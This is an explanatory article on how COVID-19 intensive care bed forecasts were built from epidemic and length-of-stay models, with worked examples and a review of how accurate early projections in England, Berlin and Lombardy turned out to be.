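# Forecasting intensive care bed demand in the COVID-19 surges: how the models worked and how accurate the early projections were

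## How a forecast of intensive care beds is built

Intensive care is hospital care for patients whose organs are failing, many of them on a ventilator. A forecast of intensive care beds estimates how many of these patients a hospital, region or country will have on a future day. Researchers had previously sized intensive care units (ICUs) with formulas from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, usually assuming that patients arrived at a steady rate. In early 2020, COVID-19 arrivals were doubling within days, so forecasters combined a model of the epidemic, which estimates how many patients will arrive, with a model of hospital care, which estimates how many beds they will fill. In a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 95% of the countries that responded had used modelling to plan critical care and hospital resources in the first two years of the pandemic, according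 to Haywood in *Lessons from the COVID-19 critical care surge*.

### Why planners watched intensive care

In January 2020 England had 4,123 adult critical care beds, and patients already filled 3,423 of them, according to The King's Fund's *Critical care services in the English NHS* (2020). That left 700 for a country of about 56 million people. The English figure includes high dependency beds, for patients with a single failing organ, as well as intensive care beds. Other countries count beds differently, so international comparisons are rough. OECD figures give an average of 14.1 intensive care beds per 100,000 people in 2019, and Haywood reports a range from 2.9 in Costa Rica to 43.2 in the Czech Republic.

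A hospital cannot add intensive care beds quickly, because each one needs a trained nurse as well as a ventilator and a room. English standards call for one registered nurse for each intensive care patient.

COVID-19 patients also stayed a long time. A small, early study from Wuhan found a median of seven days in the ICU for patients who died and at least four weeks for those who survived. Verelst, Kuylen and Beutels (2020), in *Indications for healthcare surge capacity in European countries facing an exponential increase*, relied on that study when devising a measure of healthcare pressure that could be compared across countries. They divided each country's deaths over the previous 21 days by its staff and beds, using deaths because testing differed too much for case counts to be comparable. French records later showed long stays too. Of the 1,321 hospital patients in *Trajectories of Hospitalization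 in COVID-19 Patients*, one in four went to intensive care, for about a month.

The last reason was delay, since patients entered intensive care one to several weeks after catching the virus. The OECD estimated that the need for ICU beds typically doubled every two to three days in the waves before vaccination. If infections double every three days and patients reach the ICU 13 days after infection, daily infections are about twenty times higher by the time one day's patients are admitted. Most of the people who will need intensive care are then already infected but not yet in the ICU. A half-empty unit was therefore poor evidence that a region was safe.

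### From infection to ICU admission

The route from infection to bed is a chain. Some infected people go to hospital after a delay, some of those enter intensive care after a further delay, and each of them then fills a bed for a while. Every link needs a probability and a length of time. Overton, Pellis and colleagues (2021), in *EpiBeds*, set out the full chain for England in a model that supplied weekly forecasts to the National Health Service (NHS). Their values for the first wave were these:

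| Link | Share who take it | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Infection to symptoms | 45% of infected people | 4.85 days |
| Symptoms to hospital | 8% of people with symptoms | 5.2 days |
| Hospital admission to ICU | 12.5% of hospital patients | 2.8 days |
| ICU admission to leaving the ICU alive | 66% of ICU patients | 15.9 days |
| ICU admission to death in the ICU | 34% of ICU patients | 11.8 days |

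Multiplying the first three shares gives 0.45 × 0.08 × 0.125 = 0.0045, or 4.5 ICU admissions for every 1,000 infections. Adding the first three times gives about 13 days from infection to the ICU.

These numbers are not equally reliable. Overton and colleagues estimated the times in hospital from thousands of patient records and fitted the 12.5% to national hospital counts. They chose the 8% from published estimates that ranged from 3.6% to 15.5%.

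The early steps of the calculation are weak because nobody counts infections directly. *Estimating the burden of SARS-CoV-2 in France* (Salje, Tran Kiem and colleagues, 2020) inferred the number of infections from French hospital records and the risk of death per infection. It derived that risk partly from the cruise ship Diamond Princess, which had 719 infections and 14 deaths and where health authorities had tested every passenger. The paper concluded that 2.9% of infected people went to hospital, with a credible interval (the range that holds the true value with 95% probability, given the model) of 1.7% to 4.8%. Of hospital patients, 19.0% entered intensive care, after 1.5 days on average.

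Multiplying the French shares gives 5.5 ICU admissions per 1,000 infections, close to the English figure, although the individual shares differ considerably. The share of infected people who went to hospital varied widely with age, from 0.1% among women and girls under 20 to 37.6% among men aged 80 and over, so the same number of infections can fill very different numbers of beds depending on the ages of those infected.

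A forecast can also start from reported cases instead of infections, as *COVID-19: a simple statistical model for predicting intensive care unit load* (Ritter, Ott and colleagues, 2021) does. In its best fit for Berlin in March 2020, 6% of reported cases entered intensive care six days after the report and stayed 12 days. That 6% is roughly eleven times the French share, which is a share of all infections. Most of the difference probably arises because tests found only some infections, and the sicker people first. Readers can interpret an "ICU admission rate" only if they know whether it is a share of infections, reported cases or hospital patients.

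*Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic* uses the same method in more detail. It splits forecast cases by age, randomly draws the number of ICU admissions in each age group using that group's observed rate, and assigns each admission a length of stay, with an average of 14 days. The intensive care field was blank for 58% of cases in the national database, and the researchers had to assume that these entries were missing at random.

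A forecast that starts late in the chain, from hospital admissions for example, avoids the most uncertain probabilities but gives less warning. Admissions are a good guide to ICU demand three days ahead but much less useful for predicting it a month ahead, when most of the patients will be people who are still well today.

### Where the infection numbers come from

For longer horizons a forecaster needs future infections, and the commonest source is a compartmental model. The simplest version divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R), hence its name, SIR. In the notation of Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, three equations describe the flows:

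dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Each infectious person passes the virus to β people a day when everyone else is susceptible. Infectious people recover at the rate γ, so they stay infectious for 1/γ days on average. As immunity builds up, only a fraction S/N of the population can still catch the virus, so the number of new infections per day is βSI/N, where I is the number of infectious people. The model uses this daily number to calculate how many beds will be needed.

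The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one case infects in a fully susceptible population. If a case infects β people a day for 1/γ days, R₀ = β/γ. The effective reproduction number is R₀ × S/N, where S/N is the share of the population still susceptible and β reflects current behaviour and restrictions. Infections grow when the effective number is above 1 and shrink when it is below. Salje and colleagues estimated that it was 2.90 in France before the lockdown of March 2020 and 0.67 during it.

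At the start of an epidemic, nearly everyone is susceptible, so the second equation reduces to exponential growth at the daily rate β − γ. If β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, then R₀ is 2, the growth rate is 0.2 a day, and infections double every 3.5 days.

People who have just caught the virus cannot pass it on at once, however. The SEIR model adds a compartment E for these exposed people, who become infectious at the rate σ:

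dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

R₀ is still β/γ, but each generation of infections now takes longer. With an average of three days in E and the same β and γ as before, the doubling time rises from 3.5 days to 6.6. Two models with the same reproduction number can therefore give very different dates for when the beds run out.

A constant exit rate implies that many people leave a compartment almost immediately and a few stay very long. This fits intensive care fairly well, since the standard deviation of most hospital stays in the English records was close to the mean, as a constant rate implies. Incubation periods don't follow this pattern well, so Overton and colleagues used three consecutive compartments of about 1.6 days each, which makes very short and very long incubation periods rarer.

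A compartmental model needs the population, the number infected at the start, the duration of each stage and the transmission rate β. Nobody can look up β, so modellers estimate it by adjusting it until the output matches recorded cases, admissions or deaths. They must then assume its future values. The basic model also treats everyone as equally likely to meet everyone else. Versions with age groups relax this assumption but need a contact rate for every pair of groups.

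Individual-based simulations represent each person separately instead of using averages. Each person has an age, a household and perhaps a school or workplace, and at every time step the computer uses rules and chance to determine who infects whom. To simulate school closures, the modeller removes contacts at school, whereas in an SIR model the modeller has to guess how closures change β. But individual-based simulations need census-like data on households, schools and workplaces, assumptions about how people behave, and a great deal of computing time. Huang and Morris add that such models are hard to calibrate and validate.

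Statistical growth models fit a curve to past counts and extend it, without modelling transmission. The simplest is an exponential curve, which needs only a starting level and a growth rate. Ritter and colleagues say most early ICU forecasts used such curves, and object that they carry the initial growth through the whole forecast period, usually 14 days, whatever governments do. The Richards curve is S-shaped and levels off. *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 bed occupancy in wards and Intensive Care Units* (Baas, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2021) fits one to the cumulative admissions of individual Dutch hospitals, which allows forecasting without modelling infections. Time-series models such as ARIMA predict the next value from previous values and previous errors. All of these models need only a reasonably consistent series of counts. They are poor at predicting the turn of an epidemic, because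 a curve fitted to the rise contains little information about when the rise will stop.

Working systems often combine these approaches. *Forecasting local hospital bed demand for COVID-19 using on-request simulations* (D'Ambrosio, Kociurzynski and colleagues, 2023) describes an online tool built for German hospitals. The tool first estimates the reproduction number from recent reported infections. It then extends that number forward, either as a constant or as a statistical trend, and feeds it into an SIR model with random variation. A final module simulates how the resulting patients move through wards and ICUs, starting from the number of beds occupied that day in the user's hospital.

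### From admissions to filled beds

Suppose the ICU admissions are known, or at least forecast. The number of beds filled today is then a matter of bookkeeping: take each past day's admissions, multiply by the share of those patients who are still there, and add up. If A(t) is the number of admissions on day t and P(k) is the share of patients still present k days after admission, the beds filled on day t are

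B(t) = A(t)P(0) + A(t−1)P(1) + A(t−2)P(2) + …

This is an identity, so it holds for any epidemic and any treatment as long as its inputs are correct. Queueing theorists call this model an infinite-server queue, in which every arrival finds a free server, here a bed. Baas and colleagues based their Dutch forecasts on it.

For example, suppose a new unit opens empty on Monday and admits 10 patients that day, 10 on Tuesday, 20 on Wednesday, 20 on Thursday and 30 on Friday. The patients admitted each day are all present that day, and a tenth of that original group leaves on each following day.

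| Day of admission | Patients admitted | Share still present on Friday | Beds filled on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Tuesday | 10 | 70% | 7 |
| Wednesday | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Thursday | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Friday | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| Total | 90 | | 77 |

If no patients were admitted on Saturday, the same sum, with every group one day older, would give 5 + 6 + 14 + 16 + 27 = 68 beds, nine fewer than on Friday. Bed forecasts for the next few days are fairly safe because most of Saturday's patients are already in the unit on Friday. A forecast for a unit that already had patients on Monday must also count those patients and estimate how much longer they will stay.

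If admissions are steady at A patients a day, the number of occupied beds is A × (P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + …). The sum in brackets is the average number of days a patient is present, so occupied beds equal daily admissions times mean stay. This is Little's law, which Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, traces to the proof he published in 1961. In the example, the shares 100%, 90%, 80% and so on down to 10% add up to 5.5 days. If admissions held at 30 a day, occupancy would still rise from Friday's 77 beds to 30 × 5.5 = 165 and level off there. While admissions are growing, occupancy is lower than today's admissions times the mean stay.

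The law gives a quick estimate of how many COVID-19 patients a day England's 700 free ICU beds could take. The two ICU stays in the English chain, weighted by their shares, average about 14.5 days, so 48 admissions a day would have filled all 700 beds if other patients had still occupied as many beds as in January. At 4.5 ICU admissions per 1,000 infections, that is about 10,700 infections a day, or fewer than one in 5,000 people.

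### Scenarios and forecasts, demand and occupancy

The same equations can produce a forecast or a scenario projection, but the two are judged by different standards. A forecast is what the forecaster expects to happen, and later data can confirm or refute it. A scenario projection is a calculation of what would happen under stated conditions, whether or not anyone expects those conditions to hold.

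If R₀ is 2.9 and neither behaviour nor policy changes, the SIR equations predict that about 93% of the population will catch the virus. At the French rate of 5.5 ICU admissions per 1,000 infections, that means around 5,100 admissions per million people, while the average OECD country had 141 ICU beds per million. France locked down on 17 March 2020, so the lower toll that followed does not refute a calculation that assumed no change. One can still ask whether the inputs were sound and whether the people who presented the number made that assumption clear.

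Many published projections fell between forecasts and scenarios. Overton and colleagues produced weekly projections that assumed transmission would not change after the day they were made. When the government had just changed policy or was about to, modellers often also submitted several scenarios, each with a fixed reproduction number. A no-change projection is also conditional. It is close to a forecast over two weeks, because a new restriction takes a few weeks to affect hospital admissions, but over two months it is clearly a scenario.

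Occupancy is the number of beds that patients fill at a given moment. Demand is the number they would fill if every patient judged to need a bed got one. The chain and the occupancy identity produce demand, because they don't cap the number of patients at the unit's capacity, but hospitals record occupancy. The two are equal until beds run out, as they did in Lombardy and Madrid in spring 2020, where some patients who needed intensive care could not get it. After that, recorded occupancy understates demand, and a projection above it may have been correct.

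Capacity is the number of beds that hospitals can staff and equip, and it changed during the crisis. Berlin had 1,045 ICU beds in March 2020 and planned a surge capacity of 2,267 by the end of April. Hospitals reach surge capacity partly by giving each specialist nurse more patients. English guidelines of March 2020 allowed one critical care nurse to look after six patients with the help of less specialised colleagues. Normal capacity was sometimes uncertain too. Verelst and colleagues found 7,550 critical care beds for Italy in one source, with data from 2010–11, and 5,200 in another from March 2020. A warning that demand would exceed capacity by some date therefore depended on uncertain estimates of both.

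### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure of accuracy is the error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. Dividing it by the outcome gives the percentage error. For example, a forecast of 1,200 beds when patients fill 1,000 is 20% too high. The percentage error can't exceed 100% when a forecast is too low, but it has no limit when a forecast is too high. Keeping the sign of the errors shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) reports signed errors for a University of Texas model of the Austin area. The model's ICU forecasts tended to be too high, most clearly at 15 to 20 days ahead, and the errors were larger while ICU numbers were rising.

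Fitting past data well is easier than forecasting accurately. Ritter and colleagues report typical errors of 18% to 25% of average occupancy for Lombardy, Berlin and Madrid, but they measured those errors on the same days they had used to fit the model.

Most serious forecasts also include a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval, and for a 90% interval it should be close to 90%. Overton and colleagues reran their English model for two dates a month through 2020, using only the data available on each date, and compared the next 14 days with what happened. The 90% intervals contained 73% of the ICU counts, so they were too narrow. The researchers attributed some of the misses to restrictions that began during the forecast window and others to inconsistent early data. They also acknowledged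 that using single fixed values for lengths of stay may have removed some uncertainty from the projections.

However, a model can achieve high coverage by giving very wide intervals. This model's interval for 1 April 2020 was so wide that ICU numbers could have soared or fallen within it, which made it of little use to a hospital manager. Coverage also depends on the period. Almost any sensible model does well during a long stretch of stable growth or decline but badly in a month when restrictions are changing.

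## How length of stay and admission rates change the projection

In March 2020 forecasters had to assume a length of stay before many COVID-19 patients had completed one. The systematic review *COVID-19 length of hospital stay* found eight early studies that reported time in intensive care, with median stays of 6 to 12 days in China and 4 to 19 days elsewhere. Dutch modellers raised their assumption from 10 days to 23 during the first wave. When admissions are steady, doubling the length of stay doubles the number of beds needed, by Little's law. The increase is much smaller while admissions are growing.

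### Beds during exponential growth

If ICU admissions grow at a constant daily rate r and today's number is A(t), the number u days ago was A(t)e^(−ru). This reasonably describes the early weeks because, as *Characterizing the spread of CoViD-19* (2020) points out, daily admissions and the number of patients in hospital both grow exponentially in a simple model with constant transmission.

With P(u) again the share of patients still in the unit after u days, the occupancy identity becomes an integral in continuous time, with u running from zero to infinity:

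B(t) = A(t) × ∫ e^(−ru) P(u) du

The integral is the number of filled beds for each of today's admissions. If r is zero, the integral equals the mean stay, and the formula reduces to Little's law. Massey (2002) gives the general version in *The Analysis of Queues with Time-Varying Rates for Telecommunication Models*, where it counts telephone calls in progress when the rate of new calls keeps changing.

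Now suppose every patient has the same chance of leaving on any day. Stays then follow an exponential distribution, and with a mean of m days P(u) = e^(−u/m). The integral comes to 1/(r + 1/m), so

B = A × m/(1 + rm)

If every patient stays exactly m days instead, P(u) is 1 until day m and 0 afterwards, which gives

B = A × (1 − e^(−rm))/r

The growth rate is 0.693 divided by the doubling time, or 0.231 a day for a doubling time of three days and 0.099 for seven. The table shows beds per daily admission.

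| Admissions | Exponential stays, mean 10 days | Exponential stays, mean 20 days | Increase | Fixed stay, 10 days | Fixed stay, 20 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every 3 days | 3.0 | 3.6 | 18% | 3.9 | 4.3 | 10% |
| Double every 7 days | 5.0 | 6.7 | 34% | 6.3 | 8.7 | 37% |
| Flat | 10 | 20 | 100% | 10 | 20 | 100% |

The extra patients in the 20-day columns are mostly people who came in more than a week ago. When admissions double every three days, the unit admitted only a tenth as many patients ten days ago as it does today, so the total barely changes if those patients are still there. Even if nobody left, the unit would hold only 1/r, or 4.3, times as many patients as it admits in a day. A forecaster in a fast-growing epidemic could therefore have the mean stay wrong by a factor of two and see little sign of it in the data.

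### What happens after the peak

The missing beds appear when admissions stop growing. Suppose admissions double every seven days until they reach 100 a day, then halve every 14 days. If lengths of stay are exponentially distributed, occupancy is as follows.

| Time | Beds, mean stay 10 days | Beds, mean stay 20 days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of admissions | 502 | 671 | 34% |
| One week later | 666 | 967 | 45% |
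| Two weeks later | 626 | 1,031 | 65% |
| Four weeks later | 405 | 861 | 112% |

Occupancy peaks at 669 beds on day 8 with a 10-day stay and at 1,032 beds, 54% more, on day 13 with a 20-day stay. A planner who assumed 10 days when patients actually stayed 20 would have 502 beds when admissions peaked, a quarter fewer than the 671 needed, and a month later would have more than twice as many patients as planned. The planner would also expect occupancy to start falling five days too early.

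An error in the assumed length of stay changes peak bed demand less when admissions peak sharply. In *Flattening the Curve*, Palomo, Pender and colleagues (2020) calculated peak beds for bell-shaped waves of admissions with exponentially distributed stays. Their results depend only on the length of stay relative to the width of the wave, so they can be restated in realistic units. If the wave has a standard deviation of 20 days, which puts about 95% of admissions within 80 days, doubling the mean stay from 10 to 20 days raises the peak by 72%, from 18.2 to 31.3 beds per 100 patients. For a wave twice as wide, the increase is 88%, and it reaches 100% only if admissions stay level for a long time.

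### Why the mean matters, and the median misleads

When admissions are flat, the mean is the only feature of the length-of-stay distribution that affects occupancy. Medical papers usually report the median, because a few very long stays can pull the mean far above the typical stay. Bed planners need the mean because it accounts for those long stays. If nine patients stay five days and one stays 55, the median is five days but the mean is ten, and the one long-stay patient uses more bed-days than the other nine together. If stays follow an exponential distribution, the 14% of patients who stay more than twice the mean use 41% of all bed-days.

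In practice, the mean ICU stay was considerably longer than the median. In *COVID-19 scenario modelling for the mitigation of capacity-dependent deaths in intensive care*, Wood, McWilliams and colleagues (2020) fitted a distribution to 4,078 ICU admissions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and got a median of 6.5 days and a mean of 8.1. A hospital that used that median to plan for steady admissions would be 19% short of beds. In *Estimation of patient flow in hospitals using up-to-date data*, Garcia-Vicuña, López-Cheda and colleagues (2023) used ICU stays from an earlier analysis of real patients. Those stays imply a median of 12.4 days and a mean of 16.7, so planning with the median would leave a hospital 26% short.

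The gap between the median and mean length of stay was even wider in an intermediate respiratory care unit in Granada, one step below intensive care. *Data-Driven Modeling of IRCU Patient Flow in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Navas-Ortega, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 5 days and a mean of 9.0 for the unit's 249 patients. At five admissions a day, the unit would need 45 beds, but a calculation using the median would give 25.

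Some planners used the median length of stay. *When Second Best Might Be the Best*, for example, calculates hospital bed-days in Ohio from a median stay of 4.9 days, though only to illustrate a method.

Using the median length of stay instead of the mean causes an error that is hard to spot while admissions are growing. Suppose stays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 days and a median of 6.9, but a forecaster assumes that every patient stays exactly 6.9 days. When admissions double every seven days, the forecast is 5.0 beds per daily admission, which happens to be correct. When they double every three days, it is 14% too high, and once admissions level off, it is 31% too low. Early records also make the average stay look too short, because the patients with the longest stays are still in their beds. *Biased and unbiased estimation of the average length of stay* warns that most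 models of the time may have used averages that were much too low for this reason.

A long tail in the distribution of stays also delays peak occupancy. For a gently curved peak in admissions, Massey's formulas give a lag between peak admissions and peak occupancy of (m² + s²)/(2m), where m is the mean stay and s is the standard deviation. In *Tackling the Waves of COVID-19*, 89 ICU patients from hospitals near Munich stayed 13.8 days on average, with a standard deviation of 14.8 days. That implies a lag of about 15 days, compared with about seven if every patient had stayed exactly 13.8 days.

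The decline is slow for the same reason. *From individual-based epidemic models to McKendrick-von Foerster PDEs* (2020) reports that hospital beds filled quickly and emptied slowly, so its model divides the less severely ill hospital patients into short-stay and long-stay groups.

### Errors in the admission rate

The number of beds needed is proportional to admissions, and in a model that starts from infections, admissions are proportional to the share of infected people who enter intensive care. If that share is 50% too high, the bed forecast is 50% too high, whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking. Overton and colleagues used a hospital share of 8%, based on published estimates that varied widely. For a given number of infections, the lowest of those estimates would cut their forecast by 55%, and the highest would nearly double it.

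Forecasts that start from reported cases also depend on an uncertain admission rate. The age-specific rates in *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic* average 1.9% of cases entering intensive care, but they are based on the 42% of records with the intensive care field filled in. If hospitals tended to leave the field blank for patients who never needed intensive care, the true rate was lower. At the extreme, if every blank meant "no" and the blanks were spread evenly across age groups, the forecast would have been 2.4 times too high.

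Calibrating to hospital data removes much of this error. The German tool that D'Ambrosio and colleagues built calculates the admission rate by dividing the number of beds occupied today by a weighted sum of past reported cases. Each day's cases are weighted by the chance that a patient admitted that day would still be in hospital. If tests miss half of all infections, the calculated rate per reported case is twice as high, so the forecast still starts from the right number of patients.

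The same division partly offsets an error in the assumed length of stay. Suppose the true mean is 10 days, the forecaster assumes 20, and admissions are doubling every seven days. The calculated admission rate is then 25% too low, which exactly offsets the overestimated stay while growth continues at that pace. When admissions level off, the forecast becomes 50% too high instead of 100%.

But the cancellation lasts only while the admission rate holds steady. Ritter and colleagues refitted their Berlin model month by month and found that the share of reported cases entering intensive care fell from 10% in April 2020 to 4% in August. They suggest wider testing and better protection of vulnerable people as reasons. Over the same months, people aged 70 and over fell from around 20% of Berlin's reported infections to 2%. A forecast for August that used April's rate would have overestimated admissions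 by a factor of 2.5.

An error in the assumed share of infections that need intensive care also distorts long-term projections. A modeller who assumes twice the true share and fits the model to observed ICU admissions will infer half the true number of infections. These errors largely cancel in a projection for the next two weeks. But in an epidemic without restrictions, the reproduction number determines what proportion of the population eventually catches the virus, so the projected total of ICU admissions is twice what it should be.

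Fitting the share of cases admitted to intensive care and the length of stay together does not reliably determine either one. Ritter and colleagues' best fit for Lombardy in the early weeks was an ICU share of 18% and a stay of three days, although another study had reported a median stay of nine. They attribute the short stay to high mortality in overwhelmed hospitals. A simpler explanation is that the data could not separate the two numbers. Reported cases were growing by 23% a day, and at that rate a 10% share with a nine-day stay requires almost the same number of beds as an 18% share with a three-day stay. Once cases level off, the nine-day combination requires 67% more beds than the three-day one. When the researchers refitted the model to the whole of March, they got a share of 12% and a stay of five days.

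### Errors in the growth rate

An error in the growth rate starts small and compounds. In Ritter and colleagues' Berlin data, reported cases had grown by 19% a day over the period up to 30 March 2020, a doubling time of four days, but by only 11% a day in the last week, a doubling time of 6.6 days. Both rates were defensible estimates. Starting from 100 occupied beds, the faster rate leads to 1,142 beds after 14 days and the slower rate to 431. The faster projection is 1.6 times the slower one after one week, 2.6 times after two and 7 times after four. At these growth rates, doubling the mean stay from 10 to 20 days adds only 22% to 32% to the projected number of beds.

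The next table compares the three kinds of error by setting each input 25% too high. The first two rows apply to a model that starts from infections and assumes that lengths of stay are exponentially distributed. The third applies to a 14-day forecast that starts from the correct occupancy.

| Input that is 25% too high | Excess beds, doubling every 3 days | Excess beds, doubling every 7 days | Excess beds, flat admissions |
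|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stay (12.5 days instead of 10) | 6% | 11% | 25% |
| ICU share of infections | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Growth rate | 124% | 41% | Not applicable |

Even when admissions look flat, uncertainty about the growth rate affects the forecast. *Characterizing the spread of CoViD-19* estimated a growth rate of −0.022 a day, give or take 0.010, from Ontario's ICU numbers during a period of slow decline. Over two weeks, that margin alone changes the forecast by about 15% in either direction.

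Small differences in the growth rate also matter over longer periods. Ritter and colleagues' two-month projections for Berlin found that the city's existing ICU beds would be enough for COVID-19 patients until the end of May if cases grew by no more than 4% a day. At 5%, the city would need part of its planned surge capacity, and would exceed all of that capacity in June.

Chance affects the projection less than length of stay and admission rates do, except in small units. If patients arrive independently, the standard deviation of the number of occupied beds is the square root of the expected number. That is about 32 beds, or 3%, for a region expecting 1,000 patients, but four beds, or 25%, for a unit expecting 16. *Data-Driven Bed Capacity Planning Using M_t/G_t/∞ Queueing Models* (2025) uses the same result to calculate how often neonatal intensive care units would overflow.

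### Published sensitivity analyses

Navas-Ortega and colleagues compared mean stays of 7, 9 and 11 days in the Granada unit at a steady five admissions a day, for which Little's law gives 35, 45 and 55 beds. Length of stay has its full effect on bed demand when admissions are steady, so the comparison is of little use for planning for a surge.

Wood and colleagues simulated a large English hospital with 45 intensive care beds. They took the demand from Imperial College's Report 9, scaled it down to the local population, and assumed that 99% of patients who could not get a bed would die. With isolation measures in place and a mean stay of 8.07 days, they projected 1,509 deaths from lack of a bed. Cutting the mean stay by 25% reduced projected deaths by 10%, to 1,360, and lengthening it by 25% raised them by 6%, to 1,607.

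They attribute the small benefit of shorter stays partly to the long tail of the distribution, but the shortage of beds is probably the main reason. Their results imply that about 2,190 patients needed intensive care and only about 670 got it, so even much faster turnover left most patients without a bed. The epidemic curve mattered far more than length of stay. With unlimited beds and the same length of stay, peak demand was 853 beds without isolation measures, 303 with them, and 206 if the same number of patients arrived over a period 50% longer.

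*Early Phase of the COVID-19 Outbreak in Hungary and Post-Lockdown Scenarios* similarly found, across hundreds of simulations, that peak ICU demand depended crucially on the probability of severe disease and the shape of the epidemic curve.

*An Agile Systems Modeling Framework for Bed Resource Planning During COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lam, Pourghaderi and colleagues, 2022) varied several inputs at once to project bed demand at Singapore General Hospital. The median ICU stay ranged from 7 to 18 days, with a central value of 10, and the hospital's share of national demand ranged from 4% to 8%. The ICU rate among infected migrant workers, who made up most cases, ranged from 1% to 3%. In the base case the hospital needed 18 ICU beds at the peak, and 95% of the simulations fell between 13 and 57. The national figure was 290, with a range of 197 to 650. The hospital's share does not affect the national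 figure, so that threefold range came from the other inputs.

Moving the peak of infections from the third week of April to the end of May had a larger effect, raising national demand from 60 beds to 540. The hospital needed up to 15 days to set up extra ICU beds, so its managers had to decide at least two weeks ahead how many to add.

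## Italy and Chile: extending the curve of patients already in intensive care

The quickest way to forecast demand for ICU beds is to plot the number of patients already admitted to ICUs and extend the curve. This method needs no estimate of infections, admission rates or lengths of stay, but the forecaster must choose the shape of the curve. In Lombardy in March 2020, two common shapes gave two-week forecasts that differed by a factor of 17.

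### Lombardy in March 2020

Lombardy, the region around Milan, had about 720 ICU beds before the crisis, and in winter patients usually filled 85% to 90% of them. By 7 March its ICUs had admitted 556 COVID-19 patients, 359 of whom were still there. In *Critical care utilization for the COVID-19 outbreak in Lombardy, Italy*, Grasselli, Pesenti and Cecconi (2020) fitted two curves to the running total of admissions and extended both to 20 March. The medical journal JAMA published this real-time forecast on 13 March.

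| Curve | Estimated growth | Forecast total by 20 March | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 36.5 admissions a day | 869 | 744 to 995 |
| Exponential | 0.246 a day (doubling every 2.8 days) | 14,542 | 8,856 to 23,879 |

The article describes the data as admissions, although one of the two captions in its supplement calls them occupied beds.

The linear forecast was already too low when the three doctors made it, because a straight line fitted to an accelerating series always eventually falls below the actual figures. The line rises by 36.5 a day to reach 869 on 20 March, which puts it at about 395 on 7 March, when the true total was 556.

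The outcome fell between the two forecasts. Grasselli, Greco and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Factors Associated With Mortality Among Patients With COVID-19*, followed 3,988 patients who entered Lombardy's ICUs up to 22 April. The first 1,715 had at least 73 days of follow-up by 30 May, so they must have been admitted by 18 March. The total on 20 March was therefore at least twice the linear forecast. The exponential forecast was roughly eight times too high, and more than three times the number of patients admitted in the whole two months to 22 April. Neither 95% interval contained the outcome, because each assumed its curve had the right shape.

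Between 7 and 18 March the running total grew at a rate of about 0.10 a day, less than half the earlier rate. The lockdown of Lombardy on 8 March can explain little of this slowdown. Patients there entered intensive care a median of 10 days after their first symptoms, and symptoms take about five days to appear, so people infected on 8 March who needed intensive care typically reached it around 23 March. Earlier measures probably contributed more. The authorities had quarantined several towns in February, and Lombardy closed its schools on 26 February, according to *The effects of containment measures in the Italian outbreak of COVID-19*. Many people had also become more careful, and a shortage of beds may have held admissions down.

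Grasselli, Pesenti and Cecconi called their projections hypothetical and used them to argue for stronger containment. Lombardy had prepared 482 beds for COVID-19 patients in 18 days, an average of 27 a day. The exponential curve projected about 165 new patients for the next day. Even a much slower exponential would soon have added more than 27 patients a day, so the argument did not depend on the forecast for 20 March being right.

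### Curves that level off

An epidemic cannot grow exponentially for long, so forecasters often use curves with a ceiling. Gitto, Di Mauro and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19*, compared three such curves on Italian data. They used the daily change in the number of ICU patients (admissions minus departures), so the running total of these changes, Y, is the number of occupied beds.

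The logistic curve is

Y(t) = θ₁ / (1 + θ₂e^(−θ₃t))

θ₁ is the ceiling, θ₂ sets the timing of the rise, and θ₃ sets its speed. The daily growth rate is θ₃(1 − Y/θ₁), which starts near θ₃ and falls to zero as Y approaches the ceiling. The curve is symmetric, so the daily increase is largest when Y is half the ceiling.

The Gompertz curve is

Y(t) = θ₁ exp(−θ₂e^(−θ₃t))

The Gompertz curve's growth rate is θ₃ ln(θ₁/Y), where Y is the number of occupied beds and θ₁ is the ceiling. The daily increase is largest when Y is 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% for a logistic curve, so more of the rise comes after the peak in daily increase. If that peak occurs when 2,000 beds are full, a logistic curve levels off at 4,000 beds and a Gompertz curve at about 5,400.

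The Harvey model, which the statistician Andrew Harvey proposed in 1984, describes the daily increase y instead of the total:

ln y(t) = β₀ + β₁ ln Y(t−1) + β₂t

Taking exponentials gives y(t) = e^(β₀) × Y(t−1)^(β₁) × e^(β₂t). If β₁ is 1 and β₂ is 0, the increase is a constant fraction of the total, which is exponential growth. If β₂ is negative, growth slows over time, and the result is close to a Gompertz curve when β₁ is 1 and a logistic curve when β₁ is 2. An ordinary linear regression estimates β₁ from the data, so the forecaster does not have to choose between these shapes.

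Gitto and colleagues fitted each model to 22, 24, 26 or 28 days of national data, starting on 25 February, and compared the forecasts with occupancy up to 3 April. The table shows the average percentage error over the 14-day forecast.

| Last day of data | Harvey | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 March | 9.0% | 18.4% | 5.1% |
| 18 March | 9.9% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| 20 March | 7.5% | 6.5% | 15.8% |
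| 22 March | 4.2% | 3.9% | 13.4% |
| Average | 7.6% | 10.4% | 11.1% |

The Harvey model had the lowest average error because it never did badly, although it was the most accurate on only one of the four dates. The Gompertz curve was the most accurate on 16 March and the least accurate four days later, which nobody could have known in advance. Over seven days the average errors were much smaller, at 3.0% for Harvey, 6.8% for the logistic and 4.4% for Gompertz.

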